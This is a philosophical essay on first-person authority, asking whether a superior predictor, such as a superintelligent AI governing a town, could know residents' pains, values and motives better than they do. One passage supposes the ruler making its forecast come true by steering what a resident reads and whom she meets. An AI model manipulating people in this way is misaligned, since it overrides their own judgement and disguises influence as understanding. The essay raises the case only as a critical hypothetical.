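# First-person authority and the better predictor: what the governed know about their own experiences and values

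## The claim that the governed know something their ruler does not

First-person authority is the presumption that a person's sincere statement about their own present mental state is true and that others should defer to it. When someone says their tooth hurts, a listener does not normally ask for proof. Philosophers discuss the presumption mainly as a puzzle about self-knowledge, but it also has a political use. Defenders of popular government have long argued that people who live under a decision know something about its effects that the decision-maker does not. This claim was easy to believe when rulers knew little about individual lives. It is harder to believe when the ruler is a superior predictor, a person or system that forecasts people's words and actions more accurately than they can. A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, might be such a ruler.

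### A town, a forecast and an objection

Suppose a superior predictor governs a town. It has years of records on every resident, and its forecasts of what they will buy, say and vote for have regularly been more accurate than their own. It replaces the dim yellow street lamps with bright white ones, which will prevent some road accidents, and forecasts that the residents will be content. Ruth has one of the lamps outside her window. She says that the light gives her headaches, that her evenings at home are no longer pleasant, that she cares about seeing the stars, and that she will not accept the lamps.

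If the ruler did not foresee Ruth's complaint, it made a mistake and she has corrected it. The case is harder if the ruler predicted her complaint almost word for word, weeks before she thought of making it, and still expects her to be content by spring. It is not obvious then that Ruth knows anything the ruler doesn't.

Ruth has made an objection, which is a statement by a governed person that a decision hurts them, leaves them dissatisfied or conflicts with their commitments. Objections consist largely of self-reports. A self-report is anything a person says, or marks on a scale, about their own mental state, such as Ruth's rating of her evenings as three out of ten on the town's questionnaire. An avowal is a self-report that directly states one's present state or attitude and is made without consulting evidence about oneself, such as "my head hurts" or "I will not accept this". If Ruth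 says "I must be unhappier than I thought, because I keep snapping at the children", that is a self-report but not an avowal, because she infers it from her own behaviour, as a neighbour could.

First-person authority covers only the present. The forecast that Ruth will be content in April does not contradict her statement in November that she is miserable, and the presumption that she is right about her current feelings does not make her the better judge of how she will feel in April.

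### The classical argument

In *Politics* III.11, Aristotle asks whether ordinary citizens should elect magistrates and hold them to account. The objection is that only someone who has mastered an art can judge it. On this view, physicians should answer to physicians, and people who know geometry will choose a geometer rightly, so the many should leave the choice of rulers to those who know about ruling. Aristotle replies partly that people of ordinary judgement, each noticing a different part of a thing, may together judge it better than a few experts. This argument would hold even if citizens had no special knowledge of their own lives. But he also says that in some arts the user judges the product better than the maker does. The householder judges a house better than the builder, the pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and the guest judges a feast better than the cook.

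These examples involve different kinds of knowledge. The pilot's judgement is a skill, which a carpenter could acquire by learning to steer. The guest's judgement is closer to what Ruth needs, but a guest who calls the feast good may mean more than "I enjoyed it", and first-person authority covers only the enjoyment.

In chapter 4 of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argues that the most ordinary man or woman has, about their own feelings and circumstances, "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's. When society overrules people in matters that concern only themselves, he says, it has to rely on general presumptions. These may be false, and even if they are true, outsiders are likely to misapply them to individual cases. He also thinks the public mostly consults its own preferences when it interferes in private conduct, and so tends to interfere wrongly and in the wrong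 place.

Mill restricts this argument to conduct that affects nobody else without their consent, so the chapter would not give Ruth a veto over street lamps, which affect every driver and pedestrian in the town. She can still use its premise about knowledge. But Mill's objection to general presumptions does not apply to a model made from Ruth's own records, and his complaint about motives would not apply to a ruler that wanted only her good.

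John Dewey wrote *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) against the proposal that experts should govern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Political Philosophy* presents the book as a defence of participatory democracy against sceptics such as the journalist Walter Lippmann. In the book, Dewey says that the wearer of a shoe "knows best that it pinches and where it pinches", even if the shoemaker is the best judge of the remedy. He then goes further, arguing that experts who form a separate class lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve and end up with a private knowledge "which in social matters is not knowledge at all".

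Dewey also makes a point that his shoe example somewhat obscures. He values voting because it forces people to consult and argue beforehand, which uncovers needs and troubles they had recognised only confusedly. On that view, the governed form some of their knowledge as they object and answer one another, so a ruler who skipped the discussion would find that knowledge incomplete.

None of the three sets the argument out in steps, but a fair reconstruction would be:

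1. Whether a measure is good depends partly on what the governed feel, whether they are satisfied and what they care about.
2. The governed know things about these effects on themselves that their ruler does not.
3. Their objections convey that knowledge.
4. A ruler who wants to govern well needs any knowledge that bears on whether its measures are good.

It follows that a ruler who wants to govern well needs to hear objections, however great its technical skill.

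Premise 2 is the one that a superior predictor threatens. (Premise 3 is also open to doubt, since people lie, exaggerate and fail to find the words, but those problems exist with or without a predictor.) All three writers support premise 2 by pointing to a distance between ruler and ruled: the cook is not at the table, the public looks on from outside, the experts have withdrawn into a class. Good enough data on each resident would give the ruler much of the knowledge it lacks because of that distance.

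How much this weakens the argument depends on how one reads the premise. Mill makes the sweeping claim that the individual knows far better than anyone else, but the argument requires only that Ruth knows *something* relevant that the ruler does not. This could be true even if the ruler knew vastly more about her than she does.

### Knowing that it hurts and knowing why

Dewey's division between the pinch and the remedy applies closely to Ruth's complaint. "My head hurts" is an avowal, and first-person authority covers it. "The lamps are making my head hurt" adds a claim about causes, on which she has no special authority. She may have changed her glasses the same week, for example, and they could be the cause. The ruler could dim the lamp outside her window on some nights and not others, without telling her which, and compare her headaches. If the lamp made no difference, Ruth would have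 been wrong about the cause but still right about the pain. Someone who understands lamps would be better placed to judge whether a shade would be enough or the whole street needs warmer bulbs.

This is a problem for the classical argument because people who object to a policy nearly always say both that they are in pain and that the policy caused it. Even if they have full first-person authority about the pain, that authority doesn't cover the whole objection, and the ruler may accept everything they say about the headache and still reject it.

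The same distinction applies to a popular example from the other side, an AI doctor that the historian Yuval Noah Harari imagines in a conversation published by Talks at Google (2018). The doctor monitors a person's body around the clock and finds a cancer long before the person feels anything. It would know something vital that the patient did not, but it would not know the patient's pain better than the patient, because there is no pain yet.

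### "Better than they know themselves"

Harari turns this sort of example into a political argument. Liberal democracy, he told Talks at Google, assumes that the voter knows best and the customer is always right. He argues that this assumption worked for two or three centuries because nobody could understand you better than you understood yourself. You had privileged access to your own desires and feelings, meaning a way of knowing them that was more secure than other people's or open only to you. Harari says that this access is now passing to corporations and governments, perhaps within five, ten or twenty years, although he grants that their understanding will never be perfect. In *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full*, Harari (2020) presents the idea as a formula in which biological knowledge multiplied by computing power and data equals the ability to "hack humans".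 The formula is a slogan, and nothing in it can be measured.

Some of Harari's examples support weaker conclusions than the ones he draws. Much of what he expects sensors to detect is bodily events that he himself says the person doesn't know about, so the person had no privileged access to lose. In the Davos speech he also imagines a North Korean who claps and smiles at the leader's words while a biometric bracelet reveals their anger. That is frightening, but the bracelet takes away their ability to hide anger they already know they feel.

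Some technologists and journalists make the same claim with more enthusiasm. Razinsky (2023) collects many examples in *Better than they know themselves?*, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that Google will know you better than your partner does and perhaps better than you do. Razinsky points out that "better" can mean several things. These meanings threaten premise 2 to very different degrees.

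Knowing a person better can mean knowing something about them earlier than they do. Lev-Ram (2019), in *When Artificial Intelligence Knows Too Much (or Too Little) About You*, reports Harari telling a Stanford audience that he did not realise he was gay until he was 21, and that an AI system could have worked it out sooner. The example is hypothetical, but people can be slow to see important things about themselves. Razinsky replies that what an eye-tracker might infer about a boy of 14 is not what the man of 21 came to understand, because coming to understand oneself as gay is part of what being gay is for that person. That seems plausible about an identity, but it is less comforting about the narrower fact of whom someone is attracted to, which is all that an advertiser or a hostile government would want to know.

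It can mean *more fully*. In December 2025 The Independent reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was looking forward to AI that remembers "every detail of your entire life". Mill claimed that each person knows their own feelings *and* circumstances better than anyone else does. A complete record would probably defeat the claim about circumstances, since Ruth does not remember what time she went to bed each night last winter and the ruler has a record of it. It would not settle the claim about feelings, because even an enormous record can leave out how those evenings felt.

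It can mean *with less bias*. People tell themselves flattering stories, and a record of what they did may not support them. This is most convincing for character traits. In a classification that Razinsky takes from the philosopher Ursula Renz, people have special first-person acquaintance with their current sensations and thoughts and with their standing attitudes, such as values and intentions, but learn about their traits and capacities largely from outside. If Ruth calls herself easy-going and the ruler holds a thick file of her complaints, the file is better evidence of her character than her own description, though it is much weaker evidence of whether her head hurts now.

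Finally, it can mean *able to influence*, a power over people that need not involve much knowledge of them. A shop that puts chocolate beside the till sells more chocolate without understanding any particular customer. The danger for the town is that people can mistake influence for understanding. If the ruler forecasts that Ruth will be content by spring and then spends the winter steering what she reads and whom she meets, the forecast may come true, but that won't show that the ruler understood her in November.

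Razinsky concludes that algorithmic knowledge, however advanced, differs in kind from self-understanding and so cannot be a better version of it. Data record what a person did and what happened to them, but not what it meant to them. If that is right, premise 2 holds in its modest form. But Razinsky allows that someone might call this meaning unimportant, and does not really argue about whether it is, which is the question that matters for a ruler deciding about street lamps.

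Companies have begun to sell the idea as a product. In 2025 Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* promised an AI that "knows us deeply, understands our goals". *Zuckerberg's vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes the home assistant that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, now has in mind, which would be present while its owner sleeps, lifts weights and bakes. According to a study covered in *ChatGPT Is Building Detailed Psychological Profiles of Its Users* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), chatbots already assemble "algorithmic self-portraits" of their users from the information they retain. These portraits may be inaccurate, and how well such models predict people has to be tested by experiment.

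### Three separate questions

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg promises everyone an agent that understands "everything you care about". He also insists that people, not a superintelligence or a group of experts, should decide what matters in their own lives. The two claims are consistent because the second does not depend on people knowing themselves better than the agent does. Zuckerberg argues for it on the grounds that there is no single objective answer to what the best life is, and that concentrated power turns out badly. Debates about algorithms and self-knowledge often confuse claims about who knows a person best with claims about who should decide. *Do algorithms know better?*, an iHub research project at Radboud University, contrasts "algorithmic authority" with first-person authority, and that contrast combines at least three questions.

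One is whether the objector *knows better* than the ruler. This compares two knowers on the same matter, say whether Ruth is content.

Another question is whether Ruth's objection *adds information*, meaning that it reduces uncertainty about her state for someone who already has all the other data on her. A worse judge can still add information. Suppose the ruler judges Ruth's satisfaction correctly nine times in ten and Ruth herself only seven times in ten. If she tends to be right when the ruler is wrong, the ruler does better by listening to her. Conversely, Ruth may know beyond doubt that she has a headache and add nothing by saying so, because the ruler was already certain of it. The version of the case in which the ruler forecast her complaint word for word looks like this, though it takes more argument to settle whether a predictable objection really adds nothing.

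The remaining question is whether the objector is entitled to deference anyway. Mill says that each person is the "final judge" of their own concerns, and that any errors they make against advice matter less than the evil of letting others constrain them for their good. That could be true even of people who know themselves badly. But Mill makes the point just after his claim about superior knowledge, and it is hard to say how convincing it would be without that support. Aristotle has a more practical reason for giving the many a share in government, which is that a state that excludes its many poor fills up with enemies. This would lead a prudent ruler to listen to Ruth, but it doesn't entitle her to be believed.

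The answers may also differ from one part of Ruth's complaint to the next. It would be strange for the ruler to tell her that her head does not hurt, but less strange for it to tell her that she cares little about the stars if its records showed that she had not looked at them in years. And "I will not accept this" may not be a report at all, if Ruth settles whether she will accept it by making up her mind.

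## Privileged access and the main accounts of it

Philosophers have meant at least four different things by "privileged access", and a ruler with excellent forecasts threatens some of them far more than others. Harari, however, talks about privileged access as if it were one thing that people have had until now and are about to lose.

### Four claims about knowing one's own mind

The most ambitious claim is infallibility. A person is infallible about a kind of mental state if she cannot be mistaken when she believes she is in it, so if she believes she is in pain, she is. The converse claim is self-intimation. A state is self-intimating if being in it is enough for knowing that one is, so if she is in pain, she knows it. Philosophers also call this omniscience about one's own states. Someone could have either without the other. A person who could believe she was in pain only when the pain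 was severe would never believe it falsely, but she would not know about her milder pains.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) gives a simple case against both infallibility and self-intimation. Kate trusts her mother, but her therapist tells her that she doesn't, and she believes him because she has faith in his insight. Kate now wrongly thinks she distrusts her mother, so she is not infallible about her attitudes. She also fails to recognise the trust she has, so the trust is not self-intimating. The case becomes more worrying if a superior predictor replaces the therapist, since people would have better reason to believe it even when it was wrong. If the ruler told Ruth that she didn't really care about the stars, she might come to agree, and her agreement would then seem to confirm what the ruler had said.

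Kate formed her belief on somebody else's word, so a defender of infallibility can limit the claim to beliefs that people form by introspection, that is, by attending to their own mental states rather than observing their behaviour. Descartes thought that infallibility was possible here, but only for someone careful enough to judge no more than her awareness strictly contains, and he admitted that this rule is very difficult to follow with sensations. A common objection, often credited to Wittgenstein, is that people can be right only where they could also be wrong. Crispin Wright similarly holds that nobody is really applying a concept unless they could apply it wrongly, and calling a feeling a pain means applying a concept to it.

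Luminosity is a weaker form of self-intimation. A state is luminous if anyone in it is in a position to know that they are in it. Someone absorbed in a film may not notice her mild headache, but if headaches are luminous, she need only turn her attention to it to know that she has it.

Most philosophers now make a more modest claim, that knowledge of one's own states is *more secure* than other empirical knowledge, such as what we learn by looking. Some of them explain the difference by a causal gap. When Ruth sees a lamp, a series of events connects the lamp with her experience of it, and any of them can go wrong. On their view, no such gap separates her from her own headache. But the political value of this greater security depends on whom she is compared with. Ruth could know about her headache more securely than her neighbour does but less securely than the ruler does, unless something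 prevents every outsider from knowing about it as securely as she does.

The remaining claim, which most philosophers accept, is that each of us has some way of finding out about our own mental states that nobody else can use. Winokur (2021), in *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves*, calls self-knowledge "privileged" to the extent that it is especially secure and "peculiar" to the extent that one acquires it in a way open only to oneself. Self-knowledge can be peculiar without being privileged. For example, only Ruth can recall what she dreamed last night, but she may recall it very inaccurately.

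Each of these claims would support premise 2 of the classical argument to a different degree. If Ruth were infallible about her headaches, the ruler could never correctly tell her that she was imagining one. If headaches were self-intimating, the ruler could never discover one that she had missed. Greater security gives her only an advantage that better instruments might remove. An exclusive method does not guarantee her any advantage, but it may matter most for added information, because a judge who uses a separate method is likely to make different mistakes.

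### Three accounts of how people do it

How much of this remains true once there is a better predictor depends on how self-knowledge works. Bertrand Russell thought that we know our experiences by *acquaintance*, a direct contact that we do not have with anything outside our minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses last night's rain to illustrate two meanings of "direct". If you see wet pavement in the morning and conclude that it rained, you are aware of the rain only through being aware of something else, and various events lie between the rain and your awareness of it. On an acquaintance account, neither is true when you feel a pain, and the pain itself is part of your awareness of it. The account is most plausible for sensations, because many philosophers think that a sensation really is as it seems, so a feeling that seems to hurt does hurt.

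No outsider can share Ruth's acquaintance with her headache. The ruler might fit her with sensors, but their readings would only be indirect evidence of the headache, as wet pavement is of rain. The ruler could still be right as often as she is, since indirect evidence can be good evidence, and most acquaintance theorists concede that people sometimes have false beliefs about their own experiences.

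William James raised a difficulty in 1884 that helps to explain such errors. He argued that contact with a state is not yet knowledge of what it is, because one must also classify it, for example as pain or coldness. Some acquaintance theorists reply that a person who attends to an itch can think of its quality simply as "this", so that the itch itself supplies the content of the thought. Others return to Russell's view that acquaintance is already a kind of knowledge and needs no concepts. Either reply might work for Ruth alone in her bedroom. Acquaintance may give her something that nobody else can have, but she can't send that to the ruler. She sends a sentence, such as "I have a headache, about six out of ten", which classifies her state.

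David Armstrong gave a much less exotic account, in which a scanning process takes mental states as input and produces representations of them as output. John Locke had already compared our awareness of our own minds to a sense. In some later versions of this *inner-sense* account, the mechanism reuses the content of the state it scans, turning the belief that it is raining into the belief that one believes it is raining. The scanner only has to be reliable. It isn't a literal organ, and a person need not know how it works, just as people see without knowing anything about retinas.

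Armstrong's scanner could also register a pain that wasn't there or miss one that was, so it makes people neither infallible nor omniscient about themselves. He accepted that in principle someone's scanner could be connected to another person's mental states, which would give them knowledge of those states without inference, by a kind of telepathy. If he was right, people have privileged access to their own minds only because of how their scanners happen to be connected, and a ruler suitably connected to Ruth's brain could know about her headache in the same way that she does.

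The ruler in the town has no such link. A predictor that works from purchases, votes and bedtimes is inferring what Ruth feels, however accurately, and more records of the same sort would not turn the inference into a scan. Engineers who tried to build the link would also need to establish that they had tapped into pain and not, say, irritation. They would presumably have to ask her at some stage, which is the problem of calibration.

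Sydney Shoemaker objected that if introspection were a sense, a perfectly rational person might lack it, as some people lack sight. This "self-blind" person would have beliefs and pains and understand what they are, but would be unable to recognise her own. Shoemaker thought this was impossible. Amy Kind answered that even if every rational creature is aware of its own states, it may still have this awareness *by means of* an inner sense. Her answer is enough to defend Armstrong's account against the objection, but it doesn't explain why rationality and an inner sense should always occur together.

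Gilbert Ryle's account gives self-knowledge the least special status. In 1949 he suggested that we find out about ourselves in broadly the way we find out about other people, and that any advantage we have comes from always being present to observe ourselves and overhear our own silent monologues. Recent *self-interpretation* accounts add an argument based on what attitudes are. Wanting lemonade is partly a matter of being disposed to go to the fridge if you think there is some in it, and to feel happy at the thought of drinking it. Looking inward could hardly reveal all these dispositions, so you have to infer the desire from the thoughts, feelings and actions that it best explains.

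Krista Lawlor gives the example of Katherine, who stands by her son's crib and finds herself thinking the words "have another". They could express a real longing for a second child or be an idle daydream. Katherine imagines holding a newborn, notices that this makes her happy, and concludes that she wants another child. Peter Carruthers goes further and proposes that people use the same "mindreading" system on themselves as on others. He thinks it evolved for understanding others and that we only later began using it on ourselves.

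If these philosophers are right, a better interpreter could know our minds better than we do. Interpreting a person well takes both evidence and skill, and the ruler may have far more skill than Ruth. It has heard thousands of people say that they care about the stars and has records of what they did afterwards. But Ruth has evidence the ruler lacks, such as what she was thinking when she last drew the curtains and how her mood dropped slightly as she did. If she told the ruler about these things, it might draw a better conclusion from them than she would, though it would still need her as a witness. "I keep thinking about the stars when I draw the curtains" might be more useful to it than "I care about the stars", which is only her interpretation.

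The account covers less of Ruth's complaint than it may seem to, because Carruthers exempts any state that a person can recognise from raw sensory data alone. The mindreading system starts from those data, and a headache seems to be such a state. Quassim Cassam is less sure, because identifying even a basic sensation sometimes takes effort. Richard Moran, by contrast, objects that a person who must interpret herself to learn what she believes is alienated from the belief. His objection is one source of agentialism, the view that people know their beliefs and intentions by making up their minds.

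### Williamson's cold morning

In 2000 Timothy Williamson argued that practically no mental state is luminous, even those that seem most likely to be. If he is right, a person can feel cold, attend as hard as she can to how she feels, and still not be in a position to know that she feels cold. Srinivasan (2013) sets out the argument especially clearly in *Are We Luminous?*

A woman wakes at dawn feeling freezing. She warms up very slowly, and by noon she feels hot. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so that if she is ever in a position to know that she does, she knows it. Her confidence that she feels cold fades gradually too. Now divide the morning into moments one millisecond apart, from t₀ at dawn to tₙ at noon. If dawn is at six, there are about 21.6 million of them, and she notices no change in her feelings from any one to the next. Williamson's argument needs four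 premises:

1. At t₀ she feels cold.
2. At tₙ she does not feel cold.
3. If she feels cold at any moment tᵢ, then at tᵢ she knows that she feels cold.
4. If she knows at tᵢ that she feels cold, then she still feels cold at tᵢ₊₁.

She feels cold at t₀, so by premise 3 she knows it at t₀, and by premise 4 she feels cold at t₁. Then she knows it at t₁, so she feels cold at t₂, and so on through 21.6 million steps until she feels cold at noon. This contradicts premise 2. The first two premises describe the morning, so either the third or the fourth is false. The third is luminosity applied to someone who is paying full attention, and Williamson rejects it.

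His case for premise 4 relies on the idea that knowledge must be *safe*, meaning that a person doesn't know something if she could easily have believed it falsely. Srinivasan illustrates this with a prankster who puts a screen outside your window showing a film of rain. It happens to be raining behind the screen, so your belief that it is raining is true, but you don't know it, because you would have believed the same thing if the rain had just stopped. Suppose the woman's last moment of feeling cold is tᵢ. One millisecond later she is almost exactly as confident that she feels cold, but she is wrong, so her confidence at tᵢ was right only by luck and was not knowledge.

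The argument looks like the old puzzle of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to destroy a heap, yet removing enough of them does. But Weatherson (2004) notes in *Luminous Margins* that premise 4 covers only someone who *knows* that she feels cold, and that it produces a contradiction only in combination with premise 3. The broader claim that anyone who feels cold now will feel cold a millisecond later would lead to absurdity on its own. Premise 4 is therefore not a trick, though it could still be false.

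Selim Berker, in *Luminosity Regained*, questions the assumption that the feeling ends before the belief does. If feeling cold and believing that one feels cold depend on each other, they might end at the same moment, and the woman would never have the false belief that was supposed to undermine her knowledge. Srinivasan answers that it isn't enough for the two to end together on this particular morning. If the woman could easily have gone on believing she was cold a moment too long, her belief was unsafe anyway, and human beliefs probably do lag in this way. The dispute is therefore partly about an empirical question, whether human beliefs tend to outlast the feelings they are about.

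Weatherson describes a creature to which the argument would not apply, because a single state in its brain is both the feeling of cold and the belief that it feels cold. The belief therefore cannot outlast the feeling, even by a millisecond. He thinks it is an open question whether we have any such states. If we do, they are few, and he compares the refuge they would offer to "a small apartment with some afternoon sun".

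In *What It's Like To Have a Cognitive Home*, Duncan uses the idea that one can think of a feeling simply as "this". Duncan accepts Williamson's claims about feeling cold and being in pain, because "cold" and "pain" classify an experience and people can misapply them in borderline cases. But if someone attends to her present feeling and thinks "I feel *this*", the feeling is part of the thought. When the feeling changes, she can no longer have that thought, so she can never have it falsely. Critics may say that such knowledge is empty, like a kidnapped man's knowledge that he is "here". Duncan replies that the kidnapped man might be in Paris or at the North Pole for all he knows, whereas someone attending to a feeling of cold can rule out that she feels hot.

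Duncan may well be right, but his view raises a serious problem for anyone who wants to use self-knowledge in politics, because people can't communicate the part of it that is safest from error. If Ruth tells the ruler "it feels like this", the ruler will learn almost nothing. To be informative, she has to add that *this* is a headache and a bad one, and Duncan allows that such descriptions are only fairly reliable.

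A simpler reply to Williamson, and a more useful one here, is that intense sensations, at least, may be luminous, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to some philosophers. As Weatherson notes, the failures that Williamson's argument uncovers are always borderline cases. A person in severe pain is far from the border between pain and its absence, because she would still obviously be in pain if it were very slightly milder. She may be unable to tell exactly when the pain stops being severe, but as long as it is severe, she can know that she is in pain.

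The argument therefore gives the ruler little support. If Ruth's headache fades over an evening, there may be moments near the end when she still has it but cannot know that she does. A sensor with finer discrimination could in principle detect the pain at some of those moments, if it could identify pain at all, but nobody objects to street lamps because of such moments.

### The causes of a choice

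A more damaging challenge to self-knowledge came from psychology. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) described a study in which they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually everyone denied it.

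People also reported influences that had not occurred. Some students watched a film while a power saw was running in the hall outside. The noise made no detectable difference to how they rated the film, but 55 per cent of them said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. In another study, students read a grim passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, and some read a version without its description of a messy crib. Removing the description did not change the emotional impact they reported. Of those who had read the description, 86 per cent said it had increased the impact, and those who had not read it predicted that it would have.

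Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own responses by consulting shared theories about what would plausibly cause them, rather than by observing the actual causes. An outsider with the same theories will therefore give the same explanation. Wilson later described a similar result to the Association for Psychological Science, in *To Know Thyself, Turn to Science*. Students judged how strongly factors such as sleep and the weather predicted their own moods. Other students, guessing about the average person's moods, gave much the same answers. Wilson said that people do have private information about why they feel as they do, but that on balance it doesn't seem to give them much advantage over strangers.

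If that is right, Ruth has no special authority about her own motives, just as she has none about the cause of her headaches. She could believe she complained because of the loss of the stars when she really complained because she dislikes the mayor.

In their 1977 paper, Nisbett and Wilson deny that people have access to the processes that produce their mental states. They accept that a person knows what her current sensations are, and that she knows more than observers do about her emotions, evaluations and plans. Some readers have taken the paper to discredit introspection altogether, which goes well beyond what it supports. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that people in the stocking study may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the two researchers had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their own predictions about what would influence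 people turned out to be no better than the participants' explanations. In 2002 Wilson narrowed the thesis further, writing that people have privileged access to the actual causes of their responses to the extent that their conscious selves cause those responses, and that the 1977 argument "was wrong about such cases".

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues, more basically, that the stocking study never tested introspection of a decision. The position of the stockings was a cause of the shoppers' decision process, not a part of it, so their failure to mention it is little evidence of whether they could observe themselves deciding. This objection seems fair, but it doesn't help Ruth much, because her claim about the lamps is also about causes.

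The best recent evidence suggests that people know more about their choices than Nisbett and Wilson allowed. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran five studies with 1,144 participants in all. In the main task, people made a hundred choices between two options, such as homes to rent, that differed on nine attributes, including size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the real weights by fitting computational models to the choices. For homes, the average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, where 1 is perfect agreement; for films it was 0.57. About half of the participants in the home studies had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages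 without them were still 0.75 and 0.82.

Nisbett and Wilson could accept this much, since they expected people to be accurate when the real influences are noticeable and plausible, such as the size of a home. They would find it harder to explain why other participants, who saw all of a person's choices and earned money for accuracy, reported that person's weights less accurately than the person did. Shared theories and observed behaviour don't seem to account for everything the choosers knew.

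This result does not show that Ruth could outdo the ruler in the same way. The choosers beat only ordinary observers. Morris and colleagues judged everyone's accuracy against a model fitted to the choices, and a superior predictor would already have such a model. The design therefore cannot show that a person is right about her weights where the model is wrong.

### Different states, different methods

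Defenders of the three accounts often have different mental states in mind, so the accounts may be less opposed than they look. Acquaintance theorists mainly want to explain how we know what we are experiencing at the moment. Self-interpretation is most convincing for standing desires like Katherine's, and agentialists write only about attitudes that involve commitment, such as beliefs and intentions. *Pluralists* conclude that people have several first-personal methods and use different ones for different states. Self-knowledge at first looks like a single ability, and some philosophers, including Alex Byrne, still try to explain all of it by one method. Pluralism is less simple, but a pluralist can recover some of the simplicity by holding that one method underlies the others.

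The counterexamples favour the pluralists. It is much easier to imagine a therapist persuading Kate that she distrusts her mother than persuading her that she is in agony when she feels fine. People who are wrong about why they prefer one pair of stockings can still know which pair they prefer. Even for a single experience, Maja Spener distinguishes between deliberately attending to it, being passively aware of it and recalling it afterwards, and argues that each is reliable for some purposes and not for others. Ruth can attend to her headache as she reports it, but she relies partly on memory when she says that her evenings have become unpleasant.

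If pluralism is true, the ruler could come to know more than Ruth about one part of her complaint without getting any closer to what she knows about another. Each part therefore needs to be examined separately. Pain is a sensible place to begin, because her claim to know better looks strongest there.

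## Pain: self-report against brain measurement

The ruler would find "My head hurts" the hardest part of Ruth's complaint to dispute, and many philosophers think this follows from what pain is. Saul Kripke contrasted pain with heat. A person with a fever can feel hot in a cold room, and a stove can be hot with nobody near it, so heat and the feeling of heat can each exist without the other. On his view, anything that feels like pain is pain, and there is no pain that nobody feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Christopher Hill's version of the claim, that "there is no appearance/reality distinction in the case of sensations".

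If that is right, the ruler can never truthfully tell Ruth that she feels a headache but does not have one. It might still be able to tell her that she mistakenly *believes* she has a headache.

### From feeling pain to believing that one is in pain

What Ruth gives the ruler is a statement of what she believes, so the argument needs a step from her belief to her pain. Langland-Hassan, in *Pain and Incorrigibility*, sets it out like this:

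1. Whenever a person believes she is in pain, it appears to her that she is.
2. Whenever it appears to a person that she is in pain, she really is in pain.
3. So whenever a person believes she is in pain, she really is in pain.

The conclusion follows only if "appears" means the same in both premises, but the word can refer to either sensation or belief. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads that point in different directions, and one line looks longer even to someone who has measured both. That person sees the lines as unequal but believes they are equal. If "appears" refers to belief, premise 1 is trivial and premise 2 is the conclusion itself. If it refers to sensation, premise 2 is plausible, but premise 1 becomes the claim that nobody believes they are in pain without feeling pain, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

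This objection seems to me to defeat the quick argument, though not the idea behind it. Even if there is no difference between having a pain and feeling it, a person's belief about the pain could still be wrong. Langland-Hassan points out that people with schizophrenia sometimes believe that someone has inserted thoughts into their minds. If people can believe that, it is hard to see why nobody could falsely believe they were in pain.

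Philosophers often discuss a more ordinary candidate for a mistaken report of pain. Someone blindfolds a man, tells him that a hot iron is about to touch his neck, and presses an ice cube against it. He screams, and for a moment he would say that it burns. Perhaps he felt only cold and took it for pain. Perhaps the expectation caused real pain, as it may when Langland-Hassan's dental patient cries out at the approaching drill although the tooth no longer has a nerve. Or he may have screamed before he formed any belief. We can't tell from the story which of these happened, but the man would correct himself within seconds in any case. Such an error depends on surprise and a misleading expectation, whereas Ruth has had her headaches for weeks, with plenty of time to notice if they were something else.

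A better argument for infallibility than the quick one starts with two people slowly moving their hands towards a fire. Their sensations are the same at every moment, but as the pleasant warmth turns into pain, one of them calls it pain sooner than the other. Langland-Hassan suggests that neither need be wrong, because a sensation may count as a pain only when the person judges it unpleasant. The judgement would then help to make itself true. Goldstick (2023) also defends infallibility about pain in *Can a Thought's Whole Subject-Matter Be Itself?*, arguing that a belief can sometimes be a desire. Presumably the belief that one is in pain would then be at least partly a desire for the feeling to stop.

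Langland-Hassan's proposal has some odd consequences. Nausea would count as a kind of pain, which Langland-Hassan accepts, and a mild headache that someone never assesses would count only because she *would* judge it unpleasant if she noticed it. Langland-Hassan also admits that the case for the proposal is not conclusive. If the proposal is correct, though, the ruler could not know better than Ruth whether she is in pain, because her own judgment partly determines whether she is.

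### Wounds that nobody feels

The opposite error would be to have a pain and not know it. Soldiers sometimes fail to notice terrible injuries during a battle, and people bitten by sharks have reported massive pressure but, at first, no pain. In *When Pain Isn't Painful* (The Philosophers' Magazine), the philosopher David Bain takes these reports at face value. On that view, the soldier has a wound but no pain. One could also say that the soldier was in pain all along but was too busy to feel it.

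Philosophers have mostly rejected the idea of unfelt pain, citing common sense. Reuter and Sytsma tested whether ordinary people agree. In one scenario, as the University of Zurich describes it, a soldier is injured in combat but shows no sign of pain while the fighting lasts. Participants had to say whether he had no pain or had a pain that he did not feel. Across 17 studies, they found that English speakers generally accept unfelt pains and even think them quite common.

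These surveys are evidence about how people use the word "pain", which has at least two uses. Langland-Hassan notes that when you hit your thumb with a hammer, it is natural to say there is a pain in your thumb. But if you then put the thumb in a bucket of ice, nobody would say there is a pain in the bucket. In the first remark, "pain" can refer to the damage, while in its more basic use it refers to an unpleasant experience. If the participants had damage in mind, they were right that it can go unfelt. Some philosophers also think of pain this way. *Bad by Nature*, for example, defends the view that pains are bodily episodes that are bad in some way and need not be conscious.

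Ruth has no special authority about damage to her body. People with phantom limbs feel pain in a foot they no longer have, and a local anaesthetic can stop a patient from feeling a surgical cut at all. A ruler that found damage to her eyes before she felt anything would be in the same position as Harari's AI doctor, and would not be correcting her about how she feels.

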